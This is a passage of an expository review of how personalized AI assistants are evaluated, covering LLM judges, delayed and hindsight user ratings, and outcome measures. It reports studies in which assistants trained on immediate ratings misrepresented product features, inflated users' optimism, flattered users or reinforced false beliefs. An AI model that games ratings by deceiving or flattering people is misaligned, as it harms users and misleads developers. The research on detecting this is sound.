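| Graduate students, average | 94.4% | 56.3% | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.9% | 70.0% | 26.0% |
| GLM-5 | 58.3% | 60.0% | 9.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.3% | 52.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.0% | 32.5% | 1.0% |

The students were much better than any of these models at noticing when a response neglected something about the user, but not clearly better at noticing when it gave the user's information too much weight. They missed nearly half of the errors of this second kind. Kimi K2.5 caught more of them, but it also wrongly flagged a quarter of the good responses.

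Models often detected a problem but misidentified it. On the full benchmark, they labeled 26.6% of the under-personalized responses as over-personalized. This mistake could lead a developer to make the assistant worse. For example, if the applauding answer mentions the founder's ambition but ignores the savings, a judge that labels it over-personalized could lead the developer to reduce the assistant's use of personal information, making it even less likely to bring up the savings.

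Finding the right facts was only a small part of the difficulty. When Liu and colleagues highlighted the relevant parts of the history, the four models recognised 1.5 to 4 percentage points more errors. The models had more trouble deciding how strongly or broadly a preference should apply than deciding whether it was out of date or belonged to someone else. Liu and colleagues also checked the cases in which models had reversed the error. In every explanation, the model cited something real from the history but misjudged whether, where or how much it applied.

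Models were much more accurate when they compared responses side by side. Given both responses to the same request, they picked the better one 89% of the time. When they scored each response separately, the better one received the higher score in only 63% of pairs, and most of the rest were ties. A developer can use side-by-side judgments to compare two versions of an assistant, but they are less useful for monitoring a single answer that a user has already received. They also don't show whether the worse answer was too personal or not personal enough.

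These results depend on the researchers' own decisions about how much each fact should matter. Two annotators who hadn't seen those decisions settled their disagreements with each other, and their final decisions matched the researchers' for 86.3% of the facts. They disagreed with the researchers on the rest, and some of the students' "errors" on over-personalization may reflect the same kind of disagreement. Nobody could ask the users, because an LLM had written their histories.

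### Errors and gaps in the profile

Even a careful, informed annotator can misjudge a response if the user's profile contains errors, as MyScholarQA's profiles did. Letting users correct their profiles before annotators see them would remove many of these errors, and Balepur and colleagues built that option into their system. But this takes effort, and participants spent about 45 minutes of the interview on their profiles.

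Profiles also go out of date. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella added new facts to each profile as conversations accumulated, but the method they describe had no step for removing old ones. They instructed the model to keep only lasting traits, but even a long-term condition can improve, and people change jobs, diets and medicines. If the founder has since received a year's salary in severance pay, an annotator with the old profile will penalize an answer that correctly gives less weight to the rent. Dates on the facts would help, as long as the annotator also knows which kinds of fact tend to change.

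Some profiles contain stereotypes. While checking profiles of synthetic users, Balepur and colleagues found one that described the user as possibly not a native English speaker, based on slightly awkward phrasing. An annotator who believed this might prefer simpler language for a researcher who would find it condescending. A judge can also interpret accurate facts in a biased way. In the health study, once Gemini saw users' profiles, the odds that a conversation moved into the high-risk group were 1.46 times as high for users aged 36 or over as for users aged 18 to 25. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella attribute this to older users having disclosed more illnesses and medicines. That is a reasonable explanation, but a judge that assumed older people were frail would produce a similar pattern.

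Giving an annotator more information about the user reduces the user's privacy. An annotator judging advice about the business may have to read about the founder's savings, debts and family, and perhaps their health. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used software that removed names and email addresses on participants' own computers before upload, but a detailed history can still reveal a lot about a person. If the annotator is a model, no stranger has to read the user's conversations, but the developer must still store and process them. The researchers suggest profiles that stay on the user's device, expire after a time or remain under the user's control. Each of these also limits what an annotator elsewhere can see.

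Even a complete and current profile would miss some preferences, because the user has never expressed them. MyScholarQA highlighted the personalized parts of a report, and participants disagreed about how much it should highlight. Some wanted whole sections, while others wanted only key numbers or evidence. One participant avoided the more complex actions until the system seemed to understand the basics. Another said the proposed actions let them do what they could not perfectly put into words. These participants learned what they wanted partly by using the system, so an annotator who had read everything they wrote beforehand would still have had to guess their preferences.

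## Are users' later ratings better than their first ones?

Some of MyScholarQA's participants learned what they wanted by using it. Similarly, users who have acted on an answer may know more about it than when they first read it, which is a reason to ask them to rate it again later.

A user gives an immediate rating right after reading a response, and a delayed self-rating after time has passed or after learning the consequences. A delayed self-rating is also a hindsight rating if the user has just seen a real or simulated outcome.

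### What does a delay add?

A delay can give users distance from the conversation, knowledge of what happened afterwards, or both. Suppose the would-be founder rates the applauding answer on Monday and again on Thursday, before resigning. By Thursday, the pleasure of being called brave may have worn off, and the founder may notice that the answer leaves out rent. But nothing has happened to test the plan. If the founder liked the answer because they already believed the plan was sound, three days may not change that belief. Distance may therefore reduce how much pleasantness raises the rating without correcting the mistake of taking agreement for accuracy.

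By month seven, the founder knows whether the money lasted, and knowing this can correct a belief that time alone would not. Some users learn the outcome much sooner. Someone who asks for code can run it within a minute and see whether it works. Others never learn it, however much time passes, as when someone asks how to word a condolence letter and never hears how the family took it.

If ratings fall between the first week and the second month, a developer can't tell from the ratings whether users have calmed down or have discovered that the advice was bad. If users only need time to calm down before they can judge the advice, the developer can ask them all again two days later, but if they need to know the outcome, the developer has to wait for one or find a way to simulate it.

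### The forecast inside an immediate rating

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed argument for outcome knowledge. They criticize reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training assistants in which a model learns to produce responses that people rate highly.

Liang and colleagues start from the fact that advice helps or harms people through what they do with it. When a conversation ends, users haven't acted yet, so to rate the advice they have to predict how things will turn out. Their prediction depends on beliefs the assistant has just influenced. An assistant trained to get high ratings can get them by giving better advice, but also by making users too optimistic about the advice they got. Liang and colleagues treat this as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less trustworthy once someone optimizes for it.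 If users see an outcome before they rate the advice, they don't have to predict it, so making them too optimistic no longer raises the rating.

They define the user's utility as the sum of the benefits and harms that follow the conversation, with later ones counting for less:

U = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᴺr_N

Here r₀ is the benefit or harm at the first step after the conversation, r₁ the one at the next step, and so on for N further steps. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Each benefit or harm depends on the state of the world, what the user does and the user's preferences.

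The foresight value is the utility that users expect, given what they believe when the conversation ends. The hindsight value is the utility expected under a separate model of the world:

foresight value = E[U(s, z)], with s drawn from b(s | z)

hindsight value = E[U(s, z)], with s drawn from P(s | w)

E means the average over possible states of the world, s. The user's state of mind after the conversation is z, and b gives the probabilities that a user in that state of mind assigns to each s. P gives the world model's probabilities for each s, based on its own information, w. A response that changes z can raise the foresight value just by making b more optimistic, but it can't change P as long as the developer keeps the conversation out of w.

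The user's state of mind also affects the hindsight value by influencing what the user does next. If praise leads the founder to resign, the hindsight value includes the consequences of resigning.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the founder values success (the business earning enough before the money runs out) at 1 and running out of money at −1. After reading the applauding answer, the founder thinks the chance of success is 80%, but under the world model it is 40%. The foresight value of resigning is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the hindsight value is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. The founder will rate the answer as good advice, although following it is more likely to harm them than to help.

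An evaluation also has to cover a long enough period. Liang and colleagues prove that the error from stopping early shrinks exponentially as the evaluation covers more steps, but it can still shrink slowly. If each month counts 90% as much as the month before, an evaluation that covers the first two months leaves out 81% of the total weight, and one that covers a year still leaves out 28%. A founder who rates the answer in month two, with four months of savings left, hasn't yet seen the results that matter.

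Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and giving people bad advice to see what happens would be unethical. Liang and colleagues therefore use a language model, which they call a world model, to simulate the outcomes, and they show these to the evaluator. They name the method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). Even an imperfect simulation can remove the incentive they describe, because the assistant's wording can't influence the simulation's errors.

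An inaccurate simulation can still reward the wrong advice. If most new businesses in the simulation make money within three months, answers that encourage people to quit their jobs will tend to score well. The researchers tested the method mainly on shopping, which is much easier to simulate than the founder's next year.

### A test with shoppers

In the shopping task, a customer needs a product with a particular feature and must ask an assistant which of three options has it. The assistant can see a table of features that is hidden from the customer. Liang and colleagues score the result as follows:

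- 0 if the customer buys nothing.
- −1 if the customer buys a product that fails the requirement.
- Otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid.

In one example, a simulated customer needs a television with 8K resolution and would like the cheapest one that has it.

| Customer's choice | Price | 8K resolution | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $1,860 | Yes | 1,438 / 1,860 = 0.77 |
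| Option B | $1,010 | Not specified | −1 |
| Option C | $1,438 | Yes | 1,438 / 1,438 = 1 |
| Nothing | – | – | 0 |

An assistant trained on immediate feedback told the customer that B had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it. An assistant trained on simulated hindsight recommended C. In both cases the customer left the conversation believing they had found the cheapest suitable television, so immediate ratings of the two assistants were unlikely to differ.

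The researchers trained several such assistants, using a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, to play the customer and supply the outcomes. One version of Llama-2-7B trained on immediate feedback had an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average utility of −0.71. The version trained on simulated hindsight had a lower rating, 0.41, but a higher utility, 0.18. When Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes itself, less accurately, the utility was still 0.12, so a fairly weak simulator was good enough for this task.

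Training had only a small effect on flattery outside the shop. One benchmark measures how much a model's answers shift when the user's stated preferences change, and lower scores are better. The original Llama-3-8B scored 0.685. It scored 0.700 after training on immediate feedback and 0.667 after training on hindsight feedback.

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people recruited online, using 10 shopping scenarios. Half used the version trained on immediate feedback, and half used the one trained on simulated hindsight. Each participant received a requirement, asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated their satisfaction again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

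| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' decisions to return the product | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A developer with only the immediate ratings would have considered the two assistants equally good. In the hindsight ratings, the assistant with the higher utility scores was ahead by more than a point.

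Users who gave the hindsight-trained assistant higher immediate ratings also tended to have higher utility, but the researchers found no significant relationship for the other assistant. So how informative immediate ratings are may depend on how honest the assistant is. A developer can't assume that ratings that worked well for one model will work for the next, particularly if the next model was trained on them.

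The median participant finished in just under five minutes, so the passage of time explains almost none of the drop from 3.74 to 2.65. Participants changed their minds because they learned a fact. This is good evidence that people can recognize a misleading answer once they know the outcome, but the experiment made the task easy in several ways.

The researchers told participants what they needed, and whether a product met a requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television, was a matter of fact. The experiment therefore doesn't cover taste or the harder problem of working out what one needs, which may require using the product for a while.

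The outcome was also unusually clear because it was the fact that the assistant had misrepresented. By contrast, a founder who runs out of money can blame the plan, a slow market or an unreliable supplier, and may never know whether the assistant's advice made the difference. Participants who bought nothing learned nothing new before giving their second rating.

### Asking again two days later

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, had people rate real conversations twice. Eight participants used BITE, a browser extension, for two weeks. BITE displayed a rating request when they talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini about something likely to lead to action, such as travel, shopping or homework. It displayed another if they later opened an email that seemed related, such as a booking confirmation. The second request included the original prompt and response.

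Participants rated 71 conversations both times, on average 44 hours apart. The table shows how their ratings changed on five-point scales.

| Quality | Ratings raised | Ratings lowered | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 |

Participants rated the answers worse on every measure the second time, but only the change in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045). Five independent tests would produce at least one significant result by chance about 23% of the time.

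The number of conversations also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. All 29 changes in clarity ratings were downward, yet the p-value was 0.068. A test that treated them as independent would have given a far smaller value, so the researchers probably compared each participant's average ratings, and as few as four people may account for the whole drop. The scale could also explain some of the drop, because if most first ratings were 4 or 5, they had more room to fall than to rise.

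Interviews help explain why people changed their minds. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that it was no longer in force. Another followed a recipe that had looked useful, needed YouTube to understand parts of it, and ended up with less food than expected. A third rated an answer more relevant and accurate after reading several papers on the subject. Gebreegziabher and colleagues conclude that checking and using the answers mattered more than the passage of time alone.

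That fits the shopping experiment, but BITE can't confirm it, because no comparison group rated its answers again without new information. The surveys themselves may also have affected the ratings. One participant said the repeated surveys had made them more aware of how readily the assistants affirmed them, and more sceptical of praise. That may have been good for the participant, but it means the second ratings don't show what users would think without the surveys.

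More than two-thirds of the conversations BITE recorded were about homework, and few were about careers or relationships, where flattery is probably more tempting. Forty-four hours is long enough to hand in an assignment or book a hotel, but not to learn whether leaving a job was a mistake. Gebreegziabher and colleagues call for studies that follow people for weeks or months.

### Approval and regret in real conversations

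Some users return to a conversation after acting on what the assistant told them and report the outcome. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026), a study led from Anthropic, looked for such cases in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the company's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025.

They were studying disempowerment, their term for when an assistant leads users to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Since they could rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values, they mainly measured the potential for these harms. For example, a conversation had potential for "action distortion" if the user handed over personal decisions to the assistant and asked for word-for-word messages to send to a partner.

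A small model first screened out conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the rest for potential harm, from none to severe. It also checked the moderate and severe cases for signs that the harm had occurred, such as regret or actions based on a false belief. More than 95% of Claude's grades were within one level of a human's. To protect users' privacy, the researchers read summaries of groups of conversations instead of individual transcripts.

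The harms were rare. The most common severe category was severe potential for "reality distortion", meaning false beliefs, at 0.076% of conversations. Signs that a false belief had actually taken hold appeared in 0.048% (about one in 2,100), and signs of an action that conflicted with the user's values in 0.018% (about one in 5,600).

Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. Users rated whole conversations, and it is unknown how they would have rated a different answer. But they evidently didn't find these conversations unpleasant or alarming enough to give them a thumbs-down.

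Among conversations with signs of actual harm, approval varied with the type of harm. It was well below average when users had acted against their values or adopted value judgments that weren't their own. In one group of about 50 cases from the December data, people had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached to partners, family members or people they were dating. Many regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me". Approval was above average when users had come to hold false beliefs. In another group of about 50, users had adopted elaborate conspiracy theories, which most still believed, and acted on them, in some cases ending relationships or losing money.

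The low approval in the first case is partly a result of the method, since the model treated expressions of regret as one sign that a conversation was harmful. People who say they regret following advice will tend to rate it badly. That doesn't explain the high approval in the second case, which shows that waiting doesn't always correct a rating. A hindsight rating corrects an immediate one only if the user recognizes the outcome as bad and connects it with the advice. If an assistant has convinced a user that their family is plotting against them, the user may take the family's alarm as further proof and rate the assistant even higher.

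In terms of Liang and colleagues' formula, the response has changed the beliefs the user will later use to interpret the outcome. Their shoppers avoided this problem because the researchers told them whether the product met the requirement, but a user at home has no one to tell them how the advice turned out. Cheng and colleagues' participants became more convinced that they were right after talking to a sycophantic chatbot. If that conviction lasts, a participant whose friend stops calling may blame the friend instead of the advice.

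### Who answers the second time?

Delayed ratings also depend on who replies. Sharma and colleagues treat their figures for actual harm as lower bounds, partly because a user who regrets following Claude's advice may never go back to say so. If 60 of 100 users are satisfied after six months and 40 are disappointed, a follow-up answered by half of the satisfied users and a tenth of the disappointed ones would bring 34 replies, of which 30, or 88%, would be favourable.

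BITE recorded 182 conversations, but 111 of them lacked at least one of the two ratings. Participants could ignore the rating requests, and the second request appeared only if they opened an email that shared enough words with the conversation. BITE could not detect outcomes such as a quarrel at home or a purchase in a shop.

Longer studies also lose participants, even when they pay them to stay. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had people talk to an assistant about relationships on five consecutive days. They aimed for about 1,140 participants, excluded those who missed a session, and ended up with 992. People who found the assistant useless or upsetting may have been more likely to miss a session.

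Researchers can keep the partial answers of people who drop out, but they then have to assume something about the missing ones. The three-week trial in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* used a standard method that assumes answers are "missing at random", meaning that people who skipped a survey would have answered much like respondents with similar earlier answers. This assumption is risky for delayed ratings. If the founder was delighted in month one and stopped replying in month seven because the money had gone, researchers using this method would infer from the earlier answers that the founder was still delighted.

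Following up a random sample of users with reminders and payment would be better than relying on volunteers. Each rating would cost more, but a hundred replies from a sample in which nearly everyone answers are more useful than thousands from volunteers.

### Memory, pride and changing standards

Users who do reply may misremember the answer they are rating. After six months, the founder may remember that the assistant supported the plan but forget that it also suggested keeping a part-time job. BITE reduced this problem by showing participants the old conversation. With their consent, it also collected a record of the websites they had visited since, and some said seeing this record helped them remember how they had reached their decision. Such reminders involve storing more about a person's life, and three of the eight participants wanted finer control over what they shared.

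People have reasons to defend a choice they have made, even with the text in front of them. The founder can't call the applauding answer bad advice without also admitting it was wrong to follow it, and the resignation can't be undone. Liang and colleagues' shoppers had little pride at stake, since the purchase was imaginary and they could return the product at once.

There is indirect evidence that people treat AI advice as their own. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), participants wrote plans with or without AI advice. Of the plans submitted after advice, 25% were more than 80% similar to what the AI had written, compared with 1% of those submitted without advice. Participants who received advice also gained more confidence in themselves and in the AI during the task than those who didn't. Their confidence may have been justified if the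 advice was good, but people who feel that a borrowed plan is their own achievement will probably judge it more leniently afterwards.

Users' standards can change too. Someone who has run a business for a year may find the advice they got as a beginner naive, even if it was right for them then. Users can also grow used to an assistant. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, repeated exposure had a larger effect than personalization on how competent, useful and close the assistant seemed to participants. Participants gave those ratings after new conversations and didn't re-rate old answers, but the results suggest that a higher rating in week six might reflect familiarity with the assistant instead of a better view of what it said in week one.

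Once people know how something ended, they tend to think they could have predicted it, which is known as hindsight bias. A founder whose company failed may insist that the AI's answer was obviously reckless, although it didn't seem so at the time. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether their results reflect this bias, better judgment or changed expectations.

A written forecast would help with several of these problems. When collecting the immediate rating, the assistant could also ask the founder when they expect their first income and how sure they are. In month seven, nobody would have to rely on the founder's memory of how optimistic or cautious they had been. If the assistant also asked the same question before giving its answer, comparing the two forecasts would show whether the conversation had raised the founder's expectations.

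### Good advice and bad luck

In hindsight, users can underrate good advice because the result was bad, or overrate poor advice because the result was good. The founder might follow the candid answer and wait until they have a year of savings, and a competitor might open in the meantime. Or they might follow the applauding answer and start the business a week before a large order arrives. Judging a decision by its result rather than by what was known at the time is called outcome bias, and a user who has just seen the result will find it hard to avoid.

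Unlike the error from flattery, though, much of the error from luck averages out across many ratings. In the earlier illustration, the bonus for pleasantness put the applauding answer ahead of the candid one. Suppose that after six months the weight on pleasantness has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1, while luck has increased the standard deviation of a single rating from 1 to 1.5. The expected ratings are now 3.6 for the candid answer and 3.2 for the applauding one, which is the right order.

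| Ratings of each answer | Chance that the candid answer has the higher average: immediate ratings | Chance that it has the higher average: delayed ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 57% |
| 25 | 8% | 83% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 97% |

A single delayed rating is therefore only slightly better than a coin toss, while the average of a hundred is quite dependable. This result depends on the invented numbers, especially the assumption that the bonus for pleasantness fades. It also assumes that each founder's luck is independent of the others'. If all the founders rate their answers during the same recession, averaging won't remove the recession's effect.

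This is especially a problem for personalized responses, because the founder resigns only once. A developer can average outcomes over many users who received a certain style of advice to learn whether that style tends to work, but the average won't show whether this answer fitted this founder. For smaller matters, such as recipes or study plans, one user may try enough suggestions for their luck to even out.

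### Advice that nobody followed

Users can report the consequences only of what they did, so their later ratings can be misleading. In one simulation by Liang and colleagues, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, but A cost $950 and B cost $770. An assistant trained on simulated hindsight mentioned only A. The customer bought it, got the racks and had no reason to complain, with no way of knowing that B would have saved $180. The utility of the purchase was 770 / 950 = 0.81.

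The researchers call this partial hindsight, since the customer learns only about the product they bought. They also trained assistants with full hindsight, in which the evaluator has all the relevant information, including what the other products would have offered. A simulator can provide that information, but real users usually can't get it. If the founder takes the candid answer seriously and keeps the job, they will have a dull year at the office, and perhaps see a friend's business do well, but they won't find out that they would have missed a month's rent.

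Delayed ratings may therefore undervalue warnings. A user who avoids harm because of a warning has little to be grateful for, while a user who succeeds after being encouraged has a business to show for it. Encouragement that fails will get some low ratings, but only from founders who reply, remember what the assistant told them and don't blame something else. To measure a warning's value, a developer would have to compare founders who received it with similar founders who didn't, looking at both what happened to them and how they felt about it.

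## Can outcomes take the place of ratings?

To compare founders who received a warning with founders who didn't, a developer needs an outcome measure, which records what happened after the response, such as a test score or the money left in an account. Praise alone can raise a rating, but it can raise an outcome measure only if it changes what the user does. Outcomes could therefore replace ratings if researchers know what counts as success and can tell whether the response contributed to it. Both conditions are easiest to meet when a question has one correct answer.

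### Do people pick the plans that help them?

A year before the MyScholarQA study, *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) compared what users preferred with what helped them. The study used 300 multi-step questions, half maths and half trivia. For each question, a language model wrote two plans, which were instructions for reaching the answer that didn't reveal it. For "where was the first tsar born?", the first step might be to find out who the first tsar was.

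Most of the 126 users first compared two plans and chose the one they thought would help them answer more accurately and quickly, or called it a tie. They then received one of the two at random. They saw its steps one at a time, with a calculator for maths or a Wikipedia search for trivia, and had three minutes to answer. The researchers collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to follow a plan.

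A plan counted as helpful if it led to correct first answers in little time. But a strong user may succeed with a bad plan, so the researchers used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's skill and the difficulty of the items together. In simplified form, the chance of a correct first answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(θ − β)))

Here θ is the user's skill, β is the difficulty of the question with that plan, and γ is how sharply success depends on skill. With γ = 1, a user with a skill of 1 has a 73% chance of answering correctly if β is 0 and a 50% chance if β is 1. A similar equation models how long users take to answer correctly. Each question has two plans, and the one with the lower difficulty counts as more helpful.

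The table shows how often various signals picked the more helpful plan. Guessing would give 50%.

| Signal | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Plan that most users preferred | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| Plan that GPT-4o preferred as a judge | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| Plan preferred by each of six reward models (models trained to score responses, mostly on human preferences) | 51.3% to 60.0% | 50.7% to 53.3% |
| Plan with which GPT-4o itself did better | 57.3% | 62.7% |

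With 150 pairs of plans in each subject, sampling error is about eight points either way. The study therefore can't show that users' preferences were better than guessing, or that GPT-4o was a better judge than the users.

The outcomes were noisy too, so users may have been better judges than the table suggests. Each plan had only eight or nine attempts on average, and some plans probably came out ahead of their partner by luck. If the plan labeled more helpful was really the better one in 75% of pairs, users who matched the label 54% of the time, roughly the average for the two subjects, would have picked the better plan about 58% of the time. If the labels were right in only 60% of pairs, those users would have picked the better plan 70% of the time. Both calculations assume that users' mistakes are unrelated to the labels' mistakes.

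Balepur and colleagues also looked for reasons behind the mistakes. Users tended to prefer plans with fewer steps and, for trivia, plans that repeated words from the question, but these features barely predicted which plan helped. Some faults appeared only when a plan was used, so users comparing plans beforehand couldn't easily foresee them. For example, one question asked about the country where the sport played by the Auckland Aces originated. Users preferred the plan that told them to find this with a single search, but when a user tried it, the search tool led to an irrelevant page. The other plan split the task into two smaller searches, and everyone who used it answered correctly.

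### Preferred plans worked no better for the person who preferred them

Balepur and colleagues tested whether individual users knew which plan worked for them, even if the majority's preference was a poor guide. They had assigned the plans at random, so they could compare users' accuracy and speed with the plan they had preferred and with the other one. They rarely found a difference. This is stronger evidence than the table because it doesn't depend on correctly labeling one plan in each pair as the better one.

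An assistant that learned the style of plan each user preferred would probably have pleased these users without making them more successful. If developers argue that users should judge responses because people know what works for them, they have to explain this result.

However, the finding doesn't show that one plan suits everybody. Suppose that half the users succeed 80% of the time with plan A and 60% with plan B, and the other half do the reverse. If users' preferences are unrelated to which plan works better for them, they will succeed 70% of the time with the plans they prefer and 70% with the others, although giving each user the right plan would raise success to 80%. The study can't rule this out because nobody could try both plans on the same question, since they would already know the answer after the first attempt.

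Personal fit also mattered little in this setting, because the plans were not personalized and no fact about the user's life affected the correct answer. Someone asking about a business knows things about their savings and family that could make their choice between two answers more informative. The users also chose before trying either plan, so their choices were predictions, unlike the hindsight ratings in Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment. A person may reasonably like a short plan even if it saves no time. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that users' preferences still matter, and warn that optimizing only for what helps people could become paternalistic.

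### Advice that people followed

Personal advice is closer to the founder's situation, but its results are harder to score. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), by Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, reports a study of 2,302 people broadly representative of the UK population. Most spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed a hobby or interest. About 95% returned two to three weeks later.

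By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem reported following the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had also received some suggestions. For some participants, chosen at random, the chatbot had access to personal details, including their answers to questions about their problem. Of these participants, 77.7% reported following the advice, compared with 73.6% of those whose details the chatbot lacked. People were about as willing to follow advice with serious consequences as they were to follow minor suggestions.

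At the follow-up, participants also rated whether the advice had made them feel better. The two groups' ratings did not differ detectably. People who had followed the advice rated it about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies and advice about problems.

The researchers combined questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep, physical symptoms and social life into one well-being score. The table shows differences on this score, with 95% intervals.

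| Comparison | Right after the conversation | Two to three weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| All personal advice, compared with hobbies | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03) | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) |
| Personalized advice, compared with hobbies | −0.07 (−0.13 to −0.01) | 0.00 (−0.06 to 0.06) |

Discussing a problem left people feeling slightly worse than discussing a hobby, and the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. By then, people given personalized advice scored 0.05 points higher on well-being than those given non-personalized advice (0.01 to 0.08), but no higher than those who had chatted about hobbies. A developer who counted only how often people followed advice would report a success for personalization and miss that it showed no well-being benefit over the control group.

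Everyone in the control group also had a conversation, so the trial doesn't rule out that the advice was better than no conversation at all. Well-being is also a very general measure. Someone who asked how to negotiate a pay rise may have got one without feeling better overall, and someone who took good advice to end a relationship may still have been miserable three weeks later.

Without the control group, the trial could have seemed to show that the advice worked. People who followed advice about a problem improved by 0.11 points more than those who didn't, but in the hobby group the corresponding difference was 0.17 points. Perhaps people ready to make changes were more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

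### Studying with a chatbot

In education, researchers can measure both students' opinions and their knowledge. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about one topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay on it. They randomly chose which students could use AI tools. The tools were ordinary chatbots, mainly ChatGPT with GPT-4o, although many students used them as tutors by asking for explanations.

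The students then took a test without AI, and another a week later. Those who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others on the first test and 3.9 points higher on the second. The others averaged 56.3% and 50.0%. Students allowed AI also rated their enjoyment 11% higher, and 88% of users said AI was helpful for the task. When the researchers asked students at the end how much AI had changed their scores, the average guess in the AI group was close to the measured effect. Students who had not been allowed AI overestimated what it would have done for them.

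Opinions and outcomes agreed in direction here, unlike in the plan study, possibly because these students had used the tool and taken a test before they estimated the tool's effect. But the agreement is between averages, so it doesn't show that the students who enjoyed AI most also learned most. A developer would need to know that to rely on one student's rating.

Students who had AI do the writing for them submitted better essays than students without AI, but did not write better ones a week later when they had to work alone. This comparison is weak, because the students chose how to use AI and only 9% of AI users, probably fewer than ten people, mainly used it this way. It still illustrates that whether an outcome counts as good depends on what the student wanted. The chatbot did well for a student who wanted to hand in a good essay that afternoon, but not for one who wanted to understand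 gene editing.

Experts' opinions of teaching may also differ from its results. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) measured what 2,383 students learned in one hour of preparation for the GRE, an American admissions test. Separately, 51 expert tutors compared lesson plans written by AI models. The experts favoured Anthropic's models, particularly Opus. Among the strongest quarter of maths students, however, four of the five AI tutors whose students gained the most on average were Gemini models. This finding was exploratory and concerned one group of students, so it is only weak evidence that a plan can impress experts without teaching more.

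### Who decides what counts as success?

In the plan study, the researchers chose the goal, a fast and correct answer, and offered prizes for it. A user who didn't mind being slow might have ranked the plans differently. With personal advice, only the user can supply the goal, and a different goal can reverse which advice comes out better. If the measure is money in the bank after seven months, the best advice for the founder is never to start the business. But the founder might be willing to lose the savings to find out whether the business can work.

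Some decisions have no correct result. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. Participants rated the AI's advice far higher than the human advice, by about 0.9 standard deviations for quality. But average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after no advice, differences small enough to be due to chance.

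One likely reason is that the AI and the human advisers suggested almost the same amount when they named one, averaging £36.70 and £35.90 respectively. The ratings must then have reflected something else, such as the AI's fuller explanations or its agreement with participants. But we can't tell from the donations which adviser served people better. Keeping the money might be right for someone behind on rent, but wrong for someone who had hoped to be generous until the adviser talked them out of it.

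As with forecasts, it would help to ask users for their goal before they read the response. The founder could write down, "I want to try this, but I must not miss the rent." Still, good advice sometimes gives people a better goal. If the founder realizes during the conversation that they mostly want to leave a bad manager, judging the answer by the original goal would penalize it for its most useful effect. But a sycophantic assistant can also change what people want, as when Cheng and colleagues' participants became less willing to repair a relationship. Outcome data can't settle whether to judge the response by the original goal or the new one.

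Once a goal is fixed, someone has to choose a measure for it, and Goodhart's law applies to that measure too. If developers reward the share of users who reach their goals, an assistant could improve its score by steering people towards easy goals. Northcutt and colleagues guarded against a similar problem by never showing the AI tutors the final test, so the tutors couldn't teach the answers.

### How many people does a comparison need?

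Even a well-chosen outcome depends on much besides the response. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each of two groups:

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

Here d is the difference between the two success rates, and p is their average. The 16 comes from the conventional choices of a 5% risk of reporting a difference where there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For success rates of 50% and 55%, d is 0.05 and p is 0.525, so n is 16 × 0.249 / 0.0025, or about 1,600 people for each version of the assistant.

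| Success rates to tell apart | People needed with each version |
|---|---|
| 50% and 70% | about 100 |
| 50% and 60% | about 400 |
| 50% and 55% | about 1,600 |
| 50% and 52% | about 10,000 |

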